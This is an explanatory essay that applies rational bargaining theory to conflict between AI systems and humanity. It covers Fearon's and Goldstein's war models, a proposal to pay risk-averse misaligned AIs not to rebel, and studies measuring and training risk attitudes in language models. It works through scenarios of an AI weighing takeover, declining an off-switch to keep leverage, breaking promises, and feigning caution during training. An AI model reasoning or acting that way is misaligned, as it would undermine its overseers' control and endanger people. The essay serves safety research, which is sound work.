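Even an AI with good odds might do better by making a deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon describes war as a costly lottery, in which each side has a chance of winning what is in dispute but both lose something by fighting. Suppose two sides dispute $100, each has a 50 percent chance of winning a war, and a war would cost each side $20. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

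The same reasoning works for any odds. Let *p* be A's chance of winning, and let *a* and *b* be the costs of war to A and B, measured as shares of what they are disputing. A prefers peace if it gets more than *p* − *a*, and B prefers peace if A gets less than *p* + *b*. The range of deals that both prefer to war is therefore

*p* − *a* < A's share < *p* + *b*

The width of this range is *a* + *b*, whatever the odds are, so luck by itself doesn't cause or prevent war. An AI with a 70 percent chance of winning can demand more than one with a 50 percent chance, but it has no more reason to fight if it can get a deal that reflects its strength.

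Fearon assumes that the sides can divide what they are disputing. He thinks they usually can, if necessary by adding payments or linking the dispute to other issues. Lasting control over everyone is hard to divide, but an AI might want it only to get something that people could share with it, such as computing power.

Fearon also assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. A leader who did would be like a compulsive gambler, willing to take one risk after another until he lost his country. Fearon doubts that many leaders have been like this, though he mentions Hitler as a possible exception.

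### Why the sides may fail to agree

Fearon asks why leaders do not settle every dispute beforehand if wars are so wasteful. One reason is that each side may know things the other does not. If both sides in the $100 example are certain they will win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. An equal division becomes unacceptable to both once each thinks it has more than a 70 percent chance of winning.

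The sides could try to correct such mistakes by sharing what they know, but each can get better terms by exaggerating its strength, so neither can simply believe the other. A side may also lose an advantage by proving its strength. If an AI did so by revealing a flaw in people's defenses, for instance, they would repair the flaw.

The other main reason is that nobody may be able to enforce a promise. Suppose humanity and an AI share $100 this year and another $100 next year. The winner of a war this year takes both sums, while the winner of a war next year takes only the second. A war costs each side $20, and the AI is growing stronger, so humanity's chance of winning falls from 80 percent this year to 30 percent next year.

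War this year is worth 0.8 × 200 − 20 = $140 to humanity. If humanity keeps the peace, it can get at most $100 this year. Next year it can expect only about 0.3 × 100 − 20 = $10, because the AI need only offer slightly more than this to avoid a war. Peace is therefore worth at most about $110, so humanity does better by attacking now.

War this year is worth only $20 to the AI, so it would accept a deal that gives humanity all the money this year and $50 next year. Both sides would be better off than in a war. But next year the AI could break its promise and keep about $90, so humanity has no reason to trust it. This problem can lead to war even if both sides know the odds exactly.

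With a smaller shift, peace could be better than war. If humanity's chance of winning fell only to 70 percent, it could count on $50 next year, and peace could be worth $150. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that the same mechanism explains both preventive wars like this one and attacks by countries that fear an enemy is about to strike first.

### Bargaining between AI and humanity

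In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to AIs with roughly human-level power and aims that conflict with ours. He argues that both kinds of failure are unusually likely in such a conflict.

In his version of the model, war destroys a share *d* of everything in dispute. If the AI wins with probability *p*, war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to the AI and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to humanity. With even odds and a fifth of the total destroyed, each side values war at 40 percent of the total, so both prefer any deal that gives the AI between 40 and 60 percent.

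But the sides may disagree about *p*. Goldstein points out that nobody has fought such a war and that test scores are weak evidence of who would win. People and AIs may also analyze the same evidence differently. Uncertainty would not be a problem if both sides made the same estimate, but he expects many people to be overconfident because they will see AIs as obedient tools. If people are certain of victory, they value war at 80 percent of the total. An AI that gives itself a 30 percent chance values war at 24 percent. Together these come to 104 percent, so no deal satisfies both.

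Goldstein also expects rapid shifts in power as AIs improve, and some bargains would cause further shifts. An AI that allowed people to install an off-switch would become weaker and might have to accept worse terms later. People who allowed an AI to improve itself would have the same problem. Goldstein thinks sudden shifts are probably more dangerous than gradual ones, because rational sides may be able to adjust their bargains to gradual change.

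His third concern is that a limited conflict could escalate. Countries at war often respect limits that both sides recognize, such as a border or a ban on a type of weapon. An AI may have no cities or civilians of its own, so the two sides could not agree to spare each other's. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one shows restraint, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50 percent likely to show it too.

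Goldstein gives reasons to expect bargains to fail but doesn't estimate how often they would. Two of his reasons may be weaker than he suggests. Weisiger thinks AGI would bring smaller and slower military gains than people expect, which would make preventive war between countries less attractive. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't. This would help in a dispute with people only if the people could check the commitments themselves.

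The model stops being useful when one side is overwhelmingly strong. Goldstein compares this case to a person stepping on an anthill. As the stronger side's chance of winning approaches 100 percent and its expected losses from conflict approach zero, it has almost no reason to offer the other side anything.

Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast those abilities grow, and trading more with AIs so that peace is worth more to them. But trade could also make an AI stronger, just as a government that gives its army more money to prevent a coup could make the army stronger. A small payment would be safer, but it would work only if the AI preferred a small certain gain to a chance of a huge one.

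### Paying an AI that dislikes risk

A risk-neutral agent cares only about the average result of a gamble, while a risk-averse agent accepts a lower average in return for more certainty. Thornley and MacAskill propose training AIs to be risk-averse about the resources they control, so that developers could pay a misaligned AI to cooperate.

Risk aversion won't deter a misaligned AI from rebelling unless the AI also gets something it values for cooperating. If cooperating and a failed rebellion would both leave it with nothing it values, then even a 1 percent chance of success is better than no chance, however risk-averse the AI is.

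A risk-neutral AI with a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe would want more than half of the universe's resources in return for cooperating. Even if people were willing to offer that much, the AI might not believe them. Thornley and MacAskill compare it with an AI that values *w* dollars according to this formula:

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*)

The first $100 raises *u* from 0 to 0.63, while all the money in the universe beyond the first $1,000 adds less than 0.0001. Suppose the AI again has a 50 percent chance of taking over, and believes there is a 51 percent chance that people will keep their promise to pay it *x* dollars. It prefers to cooperate when

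0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)) > 0.50

This is true for any payment of $394 or more. Forethought calculates that this is about ten cents a day when spread over time. If the AI were certain of receiving $800, it would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99.97 percent. Even a small element of chance in a conflict would therefore deter it.

An AI with these preferences would choose a 51 percent chance of $394 over a 50 percent chance of the whole universe. Thornley and MacAskill admit this seems unwise, but argue that the preferences are consistent, so a thoughtful AI would have no obvious reason to abandon them. A much less risk-averse AI might also be affordable. If the 0.01 in the formula were 10,000 times smaller, the necessary payment would be about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day.

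Extreme risk aversion causes a different problem, because it might lead an AI to prefer a 99 percent chance of stealing $10 to a 51 percent chance of earning $394.

Copies create another difficulty, because luck can even out across them. If many copies of an AI face separate gambles and each cares about their total winnings, then with many kinds of risk aversion they might all accept gambles that a single copy would refuse. The formula above avoids this for independent gambles, because an agent that follows it and would refuse each gamble separately would also refuse them all together.

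The proposal can't deter an AI that is more confident of winning a conflict than of being paid. Thornley and MacAskill hope people could use deals with earlier, weaker AIs to prepare for stronger ones, for example by paying them to reveal their real aims or to do safety research.

### How today's models treat risk

Recent language models tend to be closer to risk-neutral than older ones. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens, which averages 10. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as equivalent to about 7.57 sure tokens. The figure rose to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which was as close to neutral as the test could measure.

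They think newer models are more likely to calculate each option's average result and choose the higher one. The main exception among the leading models was Claude Opus 5, which was more cautious and sensitive to the situation. Its successor, Opus 5.5, often refused to choose.

The leading models became more cautious when the imaginary stakes rose from $10 to $10 million. At the top of this range, Claude Opus 5 considered an even chance of $5 million or $15 million roughly as good as a certain $8.5 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was less cautious than Opus 5, and Claude Sonnet 5 was more cautious. All of them were far less risk-averse than the AI in Thornley and MacAskill's main example, which would prefer any certain amount above $5,000,069 to that gamble.

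Models also tended to become more cautious when the researchers said the tokens would have consequences, such as giving an AI more computing power. Of 20 clear changes in behavior, 18 were towards the safer choice. GPT-5.6 did not respond to these consequences.

These results don't show what a model would do if it had a real opportunity to gain power. Mikaelson and colleagues tested only gambles with even odds, while a bid for dominance might offer a small chance of an enormous gain. They also warn that answers about lotteries may not predict how a model acts when it carries out tasks on its own.

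Other researchers are studying how far risk attitudes carry over from one situation to another. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compares models' choices in tasks such as steering a simulated drone and investing money. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) uses questionnaire scores from 29 models to predict how newer ones, including GPT 6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, respond to written dilemmas. Even if these predictions are accurate, they cover only what models write about risky choices, which may differ from what they do.

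### Training models to avoid risk

Developers can make at least some models more risk-averse. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* describes training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to choose cautiously when the stakes were low, then testing it with astronomically high stakes. Forethought reports that the caution carried over substantially but imperfectly.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead wrote a description of a risk-averse character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They trained four models with 9 to 31 billion parameters to behave as if this description were always in their prompt.

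The training made two models from Google's Gemma family almost as cautious as they were when they could read the description, but two from Alibaba's Qwen family usually improved much less. Still, when the researchers changed the question format, the best versions of the Qwen models made the intended choice 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained directly on answers to such questions. For the Gemma models, training on answers worked at least as well.

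The training also had side effects. All four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards. This could make regular payments more attractive to an AI, but it could also make it less willing to wait for better odds. The larger Gemma model became too cautious in one test and refused gambles it should have accepted.

Nobody can safely train or test an AI on a real opportunity to take over the world, so developers would have to hope that its behavior with small gambles carried over to large ones. An AI that already had ambitious aims might also pretend to be cautious during training. Thornley and MacAskill are cautiously optimistic, partly because developers can calculate exactly which gambles a risk-averse AI should accept and can therefore reward the right choice every time.

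### Whether failed attempts would help people

Some people doubt that AIs should be risk-averse at all. In an online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one critic argued that a risk-neutral AI might try to take over even when it would almost certainly fail, and that this could make people safer. A failed attempt would be much more convincing evidence of danger than an AI accepting a deal and admitting its aims. Risk-averse AIs might instead accept payments, or do nothing, until an attempt was likely to succeed.

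Thornley replied that a risk-neutral AI would probably not try unless it had more than a 1 percent chance of success. Ten independent attempts at 1 percent each would have almost a 10 percent chance of at least one success. The most convincing failures would also be the ones that came closest to succeeding. Even then, he thought, people might dismiss the attempt as one company's mistake or never hear about it.

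He argued that a risk-averse AI could provide evidence more safely. People could give it a small sum, tell it to donate the money to a particular charity, and see whether it spent the money on something else. The critic still expected this to persuade fewer people than a failed takeover would, but thought risk-averse AIs would probably be better overall if developers could make them.
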